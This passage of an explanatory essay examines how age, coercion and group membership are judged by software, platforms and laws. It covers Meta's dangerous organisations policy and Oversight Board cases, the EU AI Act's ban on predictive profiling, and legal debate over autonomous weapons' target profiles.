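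The 2014 test showed the same trade-off. The best program gave a 17-year-old a 29 per cent chance of passing for 21, and NIST found that to catch 98 per cent of people under 21, the software had to misjudge 39 per cent of older people as under 21. A shop can solve this by asking for identification, but soldiers can't ask that of someone they see through a drone's camera, and in many wars that person would have no papers to show.

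There is less evidence about the limit of 15. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* gives a result for ages 13 to 16 as a group. An average for that group can't show how often a boy of 14 would pass for 15, because the group includes people on both sides of the limit.

Error rates also depend on the photographs. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* explains that NIST now reports errors by the number of pixels between the eyes, using mugshots. Mugshots show a still face from the front, but a drone may capture only a few blurred pixels of a face behind a scarf, so nobody should assume that these error rates would hold for drone images. A system could use height or gait instead, but it would then mistake tall boys for men and short men for boys.

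### Looking for signs of coercion

Coercion is harder to detect than age, because a threat may leave no trace in the data. Bank records show the same transfer whether the shopkeeper gives $50 out of sympathy or fear. Phone records might contain a threatening message, but the Front's men could make the threat in person.

Patterns across many people can help identify coercion. If every shop on one street pays the same amount on the first of the month, and the only shop that stopped paying burned down, extortion is much more likely than voluntary donations. If 12 boys from one village disappear from their school on the day the Front passes through, they probably didn't all volunteer. But one of the shopkeepers may be a committed supporter who would have paid anyway, and one of the boys may have asked to go. The pattern justifies a presumption that members of the group were coerced, which an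 investigator can then check for each person.

An inference about coercion can also go out of date. The school records might show that the Front took a boy by force, but not whether he could leave five years later. Ongwen's trial ran for more than three years before closing arguments and included testimony about his rank, his quarrels with Kony and other people's escapes. Software working from phone records would have far less evidence for determining whether someone could leave.

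The designers of such a system therefore have to decide how it handles cases where it finds no sign of a threat. Treating that as proof of a free choice would mean blaming people whose captors hid their threats, while treating everyone as coerced would mean the system's output could never support blaming anyone. For punishment, the sensible course is to use the system only to identify the act and leave responsibility to a hearing where the person can explain himself.

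### The shopkeeper and the recruit of 14

The Front threatened to burn the shopkeeper's shop, not to kill him. A threat to property doesn't meet the Rome Statute's test of duress unless it also puts people in danger, for example because his family sleeps above the shop. Paying isn't the kind of crime that treaty covers, but a rule about payments that used its test would still exclude him from the exception. The American exemption for "substantial pressure" fits his case better. If he also sells rice to the Front's men on ordinary terms, he would need the exemption for routine transactions too.

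A rule meant to punish supporters should therefore exempt payments made under a serious threat to someone's life, safety or livelihood. A rule meant to stop the Front from buying weapons has less reason to exempt them, because extorted money can buy weapons just as donated money can. A bank could have good reason to block the transfer without treating the shopkeeper as an offender. But blocking it may get his shop burned down, so the government would have to protect him first, or trace the money to the men who collect it and arrest them. An army has no reason to attack him for paying under threat, since he isn't taking part in the fighting.

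The boy had no real choice about joining, and the Front's commander may be guilty of a war crime for taking him. Under the ICRC's guidance, the boy can still be a target, even while he sleeps and before he has gone on any operation, because the Front has trained and armed him to fight.

An exception for children would protect him only if someone recognised him as a child. With a limit of 18, the software in the table would take him for an adult one time in ten, even from a good photograph. If his face is unclear, the system should treat his age as unknown and not select him for attack. Soldiers who meet him on an ambush may still have to shoot him to save their own lives. If they find him asleep in the camp and can safely take his rifle, they do not have that reason to shoot him.

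## How platforms moderate dangerous organisations and those who praise them

Social media companies make decisions about membership and support far more often than armies do, and a mistake usually means someone loses a post or an account. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, first designates an organisation as dangerous, mainly because of how the organisation behaves. It then judges each user's post by how the post relates to that organisation. Someone who has never harmed anyone can therefore break the rules just by writing that he belongs to the Front.

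### Which organisations Meta designates

Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy has two tiers. Tier 1 covers terrorist, hate and criminal organisations. To count as a terrorist organisation, a group must be a non-state actor that carries out, advocates or substantially supports planned violence that harms civilians or causes certain kinds of serious damage. It must also intend to intimidate or influence a population, a government or an international organisation, and have a political, religious or ideological aim.

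Tier 2 includes armed groups that attack soldiers in a war but don't deliberately attack civilians. It also includes groups that prepare or call for violence, and some that repeatedly spread hatred without advocating violence.

These definitions are mostly based on conduct, applied to organisations instead of people. But Tier 1 also includes groups that the US government lists as foreign terrorist organisations, "specially designated global terrorists" or major drug traffickers. A group that only ambushes soldiers would normally belong in Tier 2, but it would move to Tier 1 if the United States listed it, even if its behaviour hadn't changed.

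According to Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals (DOI) Policy Update* (2024), the company considers removing a group from its list only if the group no longer engages in violence or hate, isn't a symbol of either, and doesn't appear on those US lists. A group that reformed could meet the first two conditions for years and stay on Meta's list because the US government hadn't removed it from its own.

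Meta focuses on behaviour but makes an exception for four ideologies: Nazism, white supremacy, white nationalism and white separatism. It considers them inherently tied to violence or to excluding people, and removes individuals and organisations that subscribe to them. An older, undated guide for Facebook reviewers gives the example "Yes, I am a white nationalist. No, I am not a racist." Reviewers had to delete that statement even if its author had never taken part in violence. The guide allowed praise for other kinds of nationalism and separatism.

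### Which posts break the rules

The table shows the main kinds of post that Meta removes. The examples come from Meta, except the last, which comes from the Oversight Board, the body that hears appeals against Meta's decisions.

| Category | What it covers | Example | Tiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glorification | Justifying a group's violence or hate, celebrating it as an achievement, or wishing to join | "Hitler did nothing wrong." | 1 and 2 |
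| Material support | Raising money, sending goods or recruiting | "Donate to the KKK!" | 1 and 2 |
| Other support | Passing on a group's messages or calling on people to act for it | Quoting the group without a caption that condemns, reports or neutrally discusses it | 1 |
| Representation | Claiming to be a member or to be the group, or running a page for it | "I am a grand dragon of the KKK." | 1 and 2 |
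| Unclear reference | A joke, an image without a caption or a positive remark, if the user's intent isn't clear | A photograph of a designated person with no words | 1 |

A user who claims to be a grand dragon of the Ku Klux Klan breaks Meta's rules by stating his membership, even if he hasn't threatened anyone or asked for money. Under Facebook's older guide, a picture of a membership card or of a tattoo with the group's logo was also enough. Meta is stricter here than the American government, whose lists it uses, because US law on material support doesn't prohibit membership alone.

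The rule makes more sense as a way to deny a group publicity than as a way to find its members. The Front's cook doesn't break the rule on representation if he never mentions the group in his posts, but a teenager who falsely boasts that he has joined the Front does. Leaders and prominent members of Tier 1 organisations can't have accounts, whatever they post.

The older guide went further in treating people as part of a group. It classified "ISIS brides", women who had travelled to Syria to serve the Islamic State, as terrorists even if they weren't known to have fought. It also said that calling a designated person a brother, sister or friend, or wishing them a happy birthday, counted as praise. If Facebook had designated the sleeping fighter, his brother could have broken the rules by wishing him a happy birthday. The current public policy doesn't mention family ties, but a reviewer could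 still treat such a message as an unclear reference.

Meta allows users to report on, neutrally discuss or condemn designated groups, but they have to make their intent clear. Meta removes ambiguous posts by default. This is the reverse of the law of war, which presumes that a person is a civilian when in doubt, and it is defensible only if users can get wrongly deleted posts back on appeal.

### From "praise" to "glorification"

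Until December 2023, Meta banned "praise" of Tier 1 organisations. Under its older guide, praise included writing that Islamic State fighters were brave or that the Sinaloa Cartel gave most of its profits to charity. The first statement is clearly admiring, but the second could be a factual claim.

In 2023 The Intercept obtained an internal memo in which Meta admitted that its "catch-all policy approach" also removed social and political discussion and made the rules hard to enforce. The problem is worst where a designated group governs or runs in elections, because people there can hardly discuss politics without mentioning it. Meta therefore decided to allow references to designated groups in 11 contexts, including elections, peace agreements, disaster relief and local services. Users would have to prove that their posts fit one of these contexts.

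On December 29, 2023, Meta replaced the ban on praise with bans on glorification and unclear references. Meta said it had heard that its definition of praise was too broad, and that it wanted a more nuanced and proportionate rule.

Glorification is narrower than praise because it concerns only a group's violence or hate. A post praising a cartel's charity work, for example, isn't glorification. But if the cartel is in Tier 1, Meta may still remove the post as an unclear reference, since that category includes positive remarks that don't glorify violence. So the change helps someone who simply says something nice about a group less than it helps someone discussing an election or a ceasefire.

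The ban also became wider in one respect, because the old ban on praise applied only to Tier 1 and the ban on glorification also applies to Tier 2. The difference may be smaller in practice, since reviewers using the older guide already had to remove praise of armed groups in the lower tiers if it explicitly mentioned violence. Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* rules for advertisements still ban praise of designated groups in any tier.

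The law professor Ángel Díaz told The Intercept that "glorification" is as vague as "praise". Meta's examples give him some support. Its older guide lists the sentence "Hizbul Mujahideen is winning the war for a free and independent Kashmir" as praise, and its current policy lists the same sentence as glorification. A supporter might write it as a boast, but a pessimistic opponent of the group could write much the same thing.

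It is also hard to predict whether a political explanation of violence will be allowed. In the older guide, reviewers had to leave up a claim that British brutality had pushed the IRA towards violence, because it explained the violence without approving of it. A post in the 2023 materials argued that the September 11 attacks wouldn't have happened without American aggression abroad. Meta treated it as glorification, although it didn't approve of the attacks either.

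### A rule that Facebook lost

Meta funds the Oversight Board, but the board operates independently. Its decisions on individual posts are binding, while its recommendations on policy are not.

The Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation* (2021) concerned Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the PKK, who has been in a Turkish prison since 1999. An Instagram user in the United States had posted his picture and urged people to discuss his solitary confinement. The post didn't mention the PKK or call for his release. Facebook (now Meta) removed it as a call to support Öcalan and the PKK, and a second reviewer agreed.

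Facebook's guidance allowed the post. In 2017 the company had decided, partly because of Öcalan's case, that users could debate a designated person's prison conditions. It failed to transfer this guidance to a new review system in 2018 and discovered the mistake about three years later, only after the user appealed to the board. It then restored the post, but said it couldn't determine how many others it had removed while the guidance was missing.

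The board held that the post didn't count as support even without the guidance, because it only asked people to discuss a prisoner's treatment. The board also blamed secrecy for how long the mistake lasted. Users can't complain that reviewers are ignoring an exception the company has never told them about.

The board recommended removing any resulting errors from the data used to train Facebook's software. In *Case regarding the support of Abdullah Ӧcalan, founder of the PKK* (2023), Meta agreed to restore the guidance but declined to change the training data. It said that it trains the software on reviewers' answers to a set of guiding questions, and that the lost guidance wasn't part of those questions.

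That reply isn't convincing. A reviewer who doesn't know about an exception is more likely to decide that a post breaks the rules, and Meta says that decision becomes a label. If many reviewers made the same mistake about Öcalan, the software could have learnt to treat discussion of his imprisonment as support for terrorism. Giving reviewers the guidance again would improve new labels but leave the old ones in place.

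### The word "shaheed"

People often translate the Arabic word "shaheed" as "martyr", but it can also refer to someone who died in an accident, a soldier who died for his country or a victim of terrorism. It is also a name. Until 2024, Meta removed every post it found that used the word for a designated person. It didn't apply its usual exceptions for news, neutral discussion and condemnation.

Meta began to reconsider the ban in 2020 but couldn't agree on a replacement, so in February 2023 it asked the board for advice. It said the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It also accepted that it was removing posts by people who hadn't meant to praise anyone, particularly Arabic speakers.

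The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, published in March 2024, gives examples of what the ban covered. A resident's post complaining about potholes could be removed if the road was named after a designated person and its name included "shaheed". A government's post announcing a designated person's death could also be removed if it used the word.

The board advised Meta to remove such posts only if they broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence:

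- a picture of a weapon
- a statement that someone intends to carry or use a weapon, or that others should
- a reference to an attack that Meta has designated

Meta had proposed six signals, including military language and references to looting, but the board thought several were too broad and preferred a shorter list. Even with that list, the exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation would still apply. They matter because a newspaper may print a photograph of a dead militant holding a rifle without admiring him.

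A minority of the board disagreed. Some members wanted to keep the ban because terrorist groups use the word to honour attackers, which may help them recruit. Others pointed out that nobody had good data on how much harm the word caused or how many posts Meta removed by mistake, and preferred to err on the side of safety.

The board commissioned research on more than 12,000 public posts after the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all described Palestinian casualties. The research shows how people commonly use the word, but it is weaker evidence about the ban. The sample couldn't include posts that Meta had already deleted, and most posts didn't refer to a designated person, so the ban wouldn't have applied to them.

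Meta then tested the board's proposal on a sample of real posts. In July 2024, it accepted the three signals, reporting in its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) that they caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes the change as effectively ending the blanket ban. SMEX, a digital rights group in the Middle East, had called Meta's earlier response to the board inadequate, partly because the company still wouldn't publish its list of designated groups or the terms it bans completely.

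### Speeches from the war in Syria

In late 2024, the rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) led the offensive that overthrew the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad. At the time, the United States listed HTS as a terrorist organisation, and Meta classed it as Tier 1. Two Facebook users in Syria shared speeches by HTS leaders.

One post, by a user who described himself as a journalist, was a video of an HTS commander telling Assad's soldiers that they could only die, flee or defect. Facebook removed it within 15 minutes, after almost 5,000 views. The other was a picture of the HTS leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, with a passage from a speech in which he urged his fighters to "not waste a single bullet except in the chests of your enemy". Facebook's software detected this post and the company removed it within minutes. HTS entered Damascus the next day, and al-Sharaa soon became interim president.

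SMEX (2025) argued that neither post broke Meta's rules. The Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025) found that both did, because they contained calls for violence and passed on a designated group's messages without a clear purpose such as reporting. A majority of the board still ordered Meta to restore them as newsworthy.

The majority reasoned that Assad's government controlled the traditional media, so civilians relied on social media to learn where the fighting was heading. A person living under such a government may also have good reason to fear adding a comment that explains why he is sharing a speech, but Meta's rule treats a missing comment as a sign of unclear intent.

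The minority replied that the posts relayed orders to kill and contained little that could help anyone stay safe. It also worried that designated groups could get around the ban by having other people share their messages. The first objection seems partly right, since "Damascus awaits you" offers little safety information. But HTS's fighters didn't depend on these two users for their orders, so removing the posts probably prevented little violence.

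One of the users asked why Facebook had allowed pictures of Assad throughout the war but not of al-Sharaa. Part of the reason is that Meta's policy counts only non-state actors as terrorist organisations. The board noted that Meta also lets users call for violence against designated groups but not against regular armies, whatever either side has done. UN investigators had found that Assad's government committed crimes against humanity and that members of HTS tortured and killed civilians. A rule based only on attacks against civilians would have covered both sides.

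Meta relaxed its rules on posts about al-Sharaa after he became president. In February 2025, it told reviewers to allow posts that shared his official statements as president, and in May it began to allow positive references to him. It didn't tell users about either change, and the guidance became public only when the board announced the case. In July, the United States removed HTS from its list of foreign terrorist organisations. When the board published its decision in October, Meta was still considering whether to remove HTS from its own list.

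The case also showed that much of the policy is hidden from users. The public version lists reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation as permitted. The internal version had 12 categories, including satire, humanitarian relief and legal discussion. Users who knew about these categories could word their posts to fit, but others had to guess what was allowed.

In *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025), Meta agreed to restore both posts and to consider a way to relax its rules during crises. It declined to formally study how its ban on sharing designated groups' messages affects civilians in wars. It said that when it designates armed groups, it considers how far they distinguish between combatants and civilians.

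### Evidence of errors and bias

In 2021 The Intercept published a leaked copy of Facebook's list. Most of the people and groups in Tier 1 were Muslim, Arab or South Asian. White American militias were over-represented in what was then Tier 3, which had much milder restrictions. Some of the imbalance presumably came from the US lists Facebook used. As with the London police lists, proving bias would require comparing groups that had behaved similarly. Outsiders can't do this for the current list because Meta keeps it secret.

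Meta showed the board its Tier 1 list. It also disclosed that it had designated fewer than 1,000 entities in 2022 and used its process for removing them fewer than 10 times. It has since revised that process and begun to check old entries. But it refuses to publish even the number of entities in each tier, saying that people might misinterpret the totals. It has stronger reasons for keeping the names secret. It fears for the safety of its staff, and groups that discovered they were on the list have sued.

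The best-known review of errors is by Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy Meta hired to examine its moderation during the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR reported in 2022 that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so it also missed more harmful posts in Hebrew. Dawn's *Meta ends ban on word shaheed* (2024) quotes the review's finding of an "adverse human rights impact" on Palestinians and other Arabic speakers. BSR didn't find that Meta intended this.

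One of the errors came from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed group. A contractor's employee took terms from the list and blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, so Instagram hid posts about the Al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest places in Islam, from searches for the hashtag.

Even a system that has the same error rate in every language can affect some users much more than others. Suppose people in Gaza mention a designated group in 100 of every 1,000 posts, because it governs them, while people in Norway do so in one of every 1,000. If all these posts are harmless and reviewers wrongly remove 5 per cent of them in both places, Gazans lose five of every 1,000 posts and Norwegians lose one of every 20,000, so Gazans lose posts 100 times as often.

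Meta (2025) reports that by June 2025 it had fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. Since November 2024, for example, it has sent Arabic posts to reviewers who are likely to understand the dialect. It expects this to reduce errors but gives no figures. Citing other priorities, it dropped plans to give users more detailed reasons for penalties and to track how common posts attacking particular groups are, including antisemitic and Islamophobic posts.

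Individual mistakes have continued to come to light. CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, describes a February 2024 case in which Meta removed an Instagram post encouraging Syrians to rebel against Assad, then reversed the decision once the Oversight Board asked about it. The board's *Link to Wikipedia Article on Hayat Tahrir al-Sham* describes a case in which Meta removed a comment that linked to an encyclopedia article about the group, and also restored it after the board intervened.

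These cases show what goes wrong but not how often, since the board hears only a small number of appeals. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to recheck a random sample of removed posts in each language, and a sample of posts that Meta left up. Meta does its own accuracy checks, but in its response on "shaheed" it said it didn't intend to publish the results for its software and didn't expect to break them down by language or region. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the new system for Arabic dialects has worked.

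### Other companies and a shared database

Companies can also act on one another's judgements. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its members share a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images, videos and other files. A member that finds a terrorist video can add its hash so that other members can recognise copies without exchanging the video itself. The board mentions Meta's use of the database among the safeguards that would remain if Meta relaxed its ban on "shaheed".

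At first, GIFCT's database covered only material connected to organisations on the UN Security Council's sanctions list. This rule was easy to apply, but it didn't cover the 2019 attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which a man who belonged to no listed organisation killed 51 people at two mosques and livestreamed the attack on Facebook. GIFCT then created a procedure for sharing hashes of attackers' videos of their attacks, whoever the attackers are. In 2021 it decided to add attackers' manifestos. Inclusion therefore came to depend partly on what a person did, rather than only on who produced the material.

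A hash can identify a video but not the reason someone posted it. The same clip could appear in a recruitment message, a news report or a human rights group's evidence of a crime. GIFCT lets each company decide what to do with a match. A company that deletes every match automatically would remove all three.

After the Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021, companies treated the group differently. Facebook continued to ban Taliban accounts because of US sanctions, and YouTube also said it didn't allow them. Twitter, now X, let the group's spokesmen keep posting and said it would enforce its rules on individual posts, including the rule against glorifying violence. Afghans could therefore read their new rulers' announcements on Twitter, but the Taliban could also use it to reach people they hoped to impress.

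### Lists or rules about behaviour

With a list, two reviewers who look up the same name get the same answer, and neither has to investigate a war to decide whether an armed group counts as dangerous. But users benefit from this consistency only if they can see the list. Governments generally publish their terrorist lists, and the board has repeatedly criticised Meta for not publishing its own.

Lists are also political. When a platform uses American lists, a decision in Washington can determine what a Syrian may post about his own government. Meta can make exceptions, but these also raise questions of fairness. Critics quoted by The Intercept contrasted Meta's long-standing limits on discussing Hamas with how quickly it allowed praise of Ukraine's Azov Battalion, despite that unit's neo-Nazi sympathies.

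A rule about behaviour could be more even-handed. A company could, for example, ban the official accounts of any force that deliberately attacks civilians, including a regular army. But it would have to work out which forces had done so while the war was still going on and both sides denied it. Reviewers couldn't investigate this for each post, so the company would still need a list of banned forces. That list would be fairer than one that includes only non-state groups, but governments would press the company hard to keep their own armies off it.

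Companies could instead judge what each post does, such as whether it recruits fighters, raises money or threatens someone. This would protect the Instagram user who wanted to discuss Öcalan's imprisonment and the resident who complained about potholes. Earlier tests found that language models follow a detailed written policy better than a short one, although they still make many mistakes. But a rule about individual posts would miss propaganda that looks harmless. If the Front ran an account showing only its fighters handing out food, each picture might follow the rule, but the account could still help the Front recruit.

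It therefore makes sense to use a list for accounts that a group runs and for fundraising on its behalf, and to judge other people's posts by what they do. Even this wouldn't settle the Syrian cases. The two speeches urged fighters to kill, so they also broke Meta's separate rule against inciting violence, which is a rule about behaviour. A reviewer would still have to decide whether the person sharing a speech was encouraging the attack or warning the neighbours about it.

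## Legal rules on machines that single people out

Meta writes its own rules on dangerous organisations and can change them at any time, whereas police forces and armies have to follow the law. Lawmakers have regulated police software much more than weapons. In the European Union, police may not use AI to label someone a likely criminal based on a profile alone. No treaty deals specifically with weapons that select their own targets, and in November 2026 a UN conference put off deciding whether to make new rules on them binding.

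### The EU's ban on predicting crime from a profile

The EU's AI Act (2024) bans a few uses of AI. One is assessing or predicting the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or on "their personality traits and characteristics" (Article 5(1)(d)). This ban took effect in February 2025. The Act still permits AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

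Recital 42, which explains the ban, refers to the presumption of innocence and states that people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour". It says that characteristics such as nationality, place of birth, address, number of children, debts and type of car can't justify suspicion by themselves.

If the Front operated in an EU country, police looking for the people who plant its bombs couldn't use software to score every resident of its home valley by age, nationality, address, car and marital status, and list those who most resemble past bombers. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban use almost the same example. But if a camera had filmed a man burying a bomb and a laboratory had found his fingerprints on it, detectives could use AI to compare his phone's movements with four earlier bombings, because they would already have facts linking him to a crime and they would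 decide what the comparison proved.

The criterion is the same in both cases, since the police are looking for people who plant bombs. The Act restricts which indicators software may use to infer that someone meets that criterion. This helps the sleeping fighter's brother, because a family tie isn't a fact about a crime he committed. The Commission's examples of banned systems also include a police tool that rates children as riskier because of a sibling's or friend's rating.

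The ban also covers some indicators based on conduct. EU data protection law defines profiling to include automated analysis of a person's behaviour and movements. A system that flagged men solely for sleeping 20 nights in the valley would therefore be profiling them.

### What "solely" lets through

A police force might try to avoid the ban by adding one fact about crime to a profile. Suppose its system flags anyone with at least 60 points, and a man gets 57 for his profile and 5 for a shoplifting warning when he was 17. He would not be flagged without the warning, so his score isn't literally based "solely" on his profile, even though the profile supplies 57 of his 62 points.

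The Commission tries to close this gap in its guidelines by requiring any additional element to be real, substantial and meaningful. An old warning for shoplifting is poor evidence about bombs, so the ban would probably still apply. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say. A learned model may also have no points table to inspect, in which case a regulator would have to remove the crime data and measure how much the scores changed.

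Tools that rely heavily on past offences are generally outside the ban. The Act classes them as high-risk, so they are subject to requirements such as human oversight and record-keeping. London's Violence Harm Assessment, which scores people for recorded violence, would probably be classed as high-risk if Britain were still in the EU.

The ban is also limited to predictions about people, not places or goods. Recital 42 gives the example of customs officers using known trafficking routes to predict where they will find drugs. An EU customs service could therefore use a boat's route to help decide whether to search it. The US military cited similar evidence to explain why it killed the six people on a speedboat.

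The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army could run the banned program on the valley's residents without breaking it. If the police used the army's program to look for ordinary criminals, the Act would apply. Its strict rule on profiles therefore protects people from a mistaken police investigation but not from a mistaken air strike. The reason for the exclusion is that the EU treaties leave national security to national governments, and the law of war already governs attacks.

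### Target profiles

With a list like Lavender's, a person at least nominally approves each attack. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without that approval. In a 2019 paper for Article 36, Richard Moyes explains that a commander using an ordinary gun chooses where and when to apply force, while a commander using an autonomous weapon chooses what to attack and the weapon's sensors determine where and when.

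The weapon needs a target profile, which is the pattern of sensor readings that triggers an attack. Landmines have a very simple profile. Moyes gives the example of an anti-personnel mine that explodes when anyone or anything puts more than 10 kg of pressure on it.

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes a more selective weapon, the Israeli-made Harpy. The Harpy circles over an area, compares any radar signals it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives onto a match. It breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact. The table compares these weapons with others, including an imagined drone for attacking the Front.

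| Weapon | Intended target | What triggers it | What else could trigger it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-personnel mine | Enemy soldiers | More than 10 kg of pressure | A farmer or a child |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Enemy vehicles | More than 150 kg of pressure | A bus or a tractor |
| Weapon that detects engine heat | Armoured vehicles | The heat of a vehicle's engine | A civilian lorry |
| Harpy | Hostile air-defence radars | A radar signal that matches its library | Another radar with a matching signal |
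| Imagined drone | The Front's fighters | The shape of a person carrying a rifle | A hunter or a policeman |

A target profile consists entirely of indicators. A police analyst who receives a score can still ask whether the person meets the criterion, but an autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches the profile. Even if the army orders attacks on "fighters", the drone's target group in practice is everyone who appears to be carrying a rifle.

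A narrower profile would reduce mistakes but miss more fighters. Moyes argues that commanders need to know what else fits a profile before they can judge whether it is safe to use in a given place. He would limit the area and duration of every such weapon's use. He would also ban weapons that target people, that can change their own profiles, or whose profiles people can't effectively understand.

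### The case against profiles of people

In the 2019 note already discussed, the legal researcher Maya Brehm sets out Article 36's objections to targeting people. One is that legal categories such as membership of an armed group don't correspond to anything a sensor can measure. For example, a soldier who has just surrendered may look much the same to a sensor as he did a minute earlier.

An army could order everyone out of an area and then send in the weapon. Brehm warns that this could reverse the presumption of civilian status, because anyone still there would have to show that they weren't a target. A grandmother too ill to leave her house would be in danger because she had stayed.

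Brehm also thinks it would be wrong to let a weapon kill people because they match a profile, even if the profile were always accurate. Soldiers may choose not to attack someone they could lawfully kill. A soldier who finds the Front's 14-year-old recruit asleep might decide to spare him, but a weapon would spare him only if someone had programmed that exception. Brehm adds that treating people as "zeros and ones" violates their dignity.

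The argument about discretion seems stronger than the one about dignity. An artillery shell doesn't recognise its victims as human either, although a person did decide to fire it at that place. A civilian shot by mistake isn't obviously better off if the shooter was a frightened soldier rather than a machine.

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. States have made similar distinctions before, for instance by banning blinding lasers and treating anti-personnel mines differently from other mines. But a weapon aimed at a tank can also kill its crew. And if the treaty banned only target profiles of people, an army could write a profile of the pickup trucks that an armed group drives, which local farmers may drive too.

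### Justifying force person by person

In an earlier study, *Defending the Boundary* (2017), Brehm points out that the law of war sometimes lets soldiers attack people as members of a category. Human rights law generally requires force to be "individuated", meaning that facts about the particular person must justify it. Human rights law governs policing, and in Brehm's view it also applies in war except where the law of war displaces it. She therefore sees some room for autonomous weapons in combat but very little outside it.

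An army might guard a base's fence with an automatic gun that fires at anyone who crosses after dark. If the Front's fighters storm the fence, the law lets the army attack them because of their role in the group. If a teenager climbs over to steal fuel, soldiers have to treat him as police would and can't shoot him unless he threatens someone's life. A target profile based on crossing the fence can't distinguish the teenager from the fighters.

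Brehm therefore wants people to keep enough control to determine in time which law applies. She argues that outside combat, a person must be actively involved in every use of force. In combat, people must actively control each attack, limit its area and duration, and be able to adjust it when circumstances change.

Under a duty to individuate, a membership rule could not justify killing outside war. If the United States isn't in an armed conflict with drug cartels, it can't justify a boat strike by showing that everyone on board belonged to a cartel. It would have to show that each person posed a threat that left no alternative to killing them.

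### The case that existing law is enough

Other lawyers and governments think the law of war can already deal with autonomous weapons. In 2016 the United Kingdom told a UN meeting that this law was "capable of dealing with an evolution in automation", as it had been with earlier military technology. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol already requires states that have joined it to review whether new weapons would be lawful.

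Sari argues in detail that the law doesn't reserve targeting decisions for people. Attackers must "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is lawful. He divides this duty into four steps: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the person or object about to be attacked is the right one. People decide that hostile radars are lawful targets before they launch a Harpy. The Harpy then gathers some of the information, checks its reliability and confirms that it is about to attack such a radar.

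The ICRC argues that only people may decide whether an attack is lawful, so they must assess every strike an autonomous weapon might make before they activate it. Sari replies that nobody can check a specific target before the weapon has found one. If the law required people to do so, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, which even the ICRC doesn't claim. He concludes that a machine may carry out any part of the duty to assess an attack if it does so well enough, but that people must normally do it themselves if they could feasibly do it more reliably.

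This argument is strong for weapons like the Harpy, which recognises a radar by the signal that makes it a radar, but human fighters emit no such signal. Sari acknowledges that verification is less direct when a system relies on learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, and both weapons he examines in detail attack objects rather than people. The ICRC's position is also easier to defend alongside its proposed ban, which would exclude the targets that are hardest to assess in advance.

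Sari also recognises that nobody can weigh the expected harm to bystanders until the weapon has chosen a target. An army could have a person make that judgement during the attack, but this would slow the weapon down. The army could leave the judgement to the machine, though there is wide agreement that current AI can't make it. Or it could program the weapon to break off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk, which would make it much less useful in a town.

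### Can a machine judge direct participation?

Direct participation in hostilities is a test of conduct, but it depends heavily on context. A villager who fires at soldiers to stop them looting his house isn't directly participating, but a camera may show only the shooting.

People who think machines could apply the test can answer that soldiers also have to infer purpose from what they see. A machine has no life to protect, so it can wait for better evidence. Engineers can also try the machine on thousands of recorded incidents before anyone uses it. Sari argues that a weapon can apply the presumption of civilian status by holding fire whenever its confidence is too low.

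Opponents can reply that a confidence score isn't the same as recognising a reason for doubt. If the system has never learned that soldiers sometimes loot houses, it may assign 99 per cent confidence to the villager being an attacker. Sari cites another lawyer's view that words such as "recognise" and "doubt" in the treaty refer to human thought. He disagrees, and thinks the law is about how well the judgement is made.

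The machine also needs a numerical threshold, but the law states the required certainty in words. According to Sari, Norway's military manual allows an attack if a person is more likely than not to be a lawful target, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". If a system's estimates were accurate and it attacked 100 people who each had a 51 per cent chance of being lawful targets, about 49 of them would not be. "Reasonable certainty" could mean 80 per cent or 99. Sari doubts that any fixed number is right, because the certainty required depends on the military value of the attack and the risk of a mistake.

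Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects AI to make the law more precise, because software needs exact parameters and the current rules leave commanders a lot of discretion. Precision could help if armies published the parameters, because governments could then compare and dispute them. If the parameters stayed secret, engineers could end up settling questions that lawyers have argued about for decades, such as whether someone who builds bombs for general stock is taking a direct part in hostilities.

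A machine may be able to apply a narrow conduct rule in clear cases, but that doesn't show it can apply the full test of direct participation. For example, an army could program a weapon to attack only people who are firing a mortar at its base at that moment. This rule would miss many lawful targets, but there is rarely much doubt about what a mortar crew is trying to do. The weapon would still have to recognise surrender and avoid bystanders. Commanders might also want to widen the rule when it produced too few targets, as Lavender's users reportedly did.

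### The UN talks after the 2026 conference

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, but not on whether the rules should be binding.

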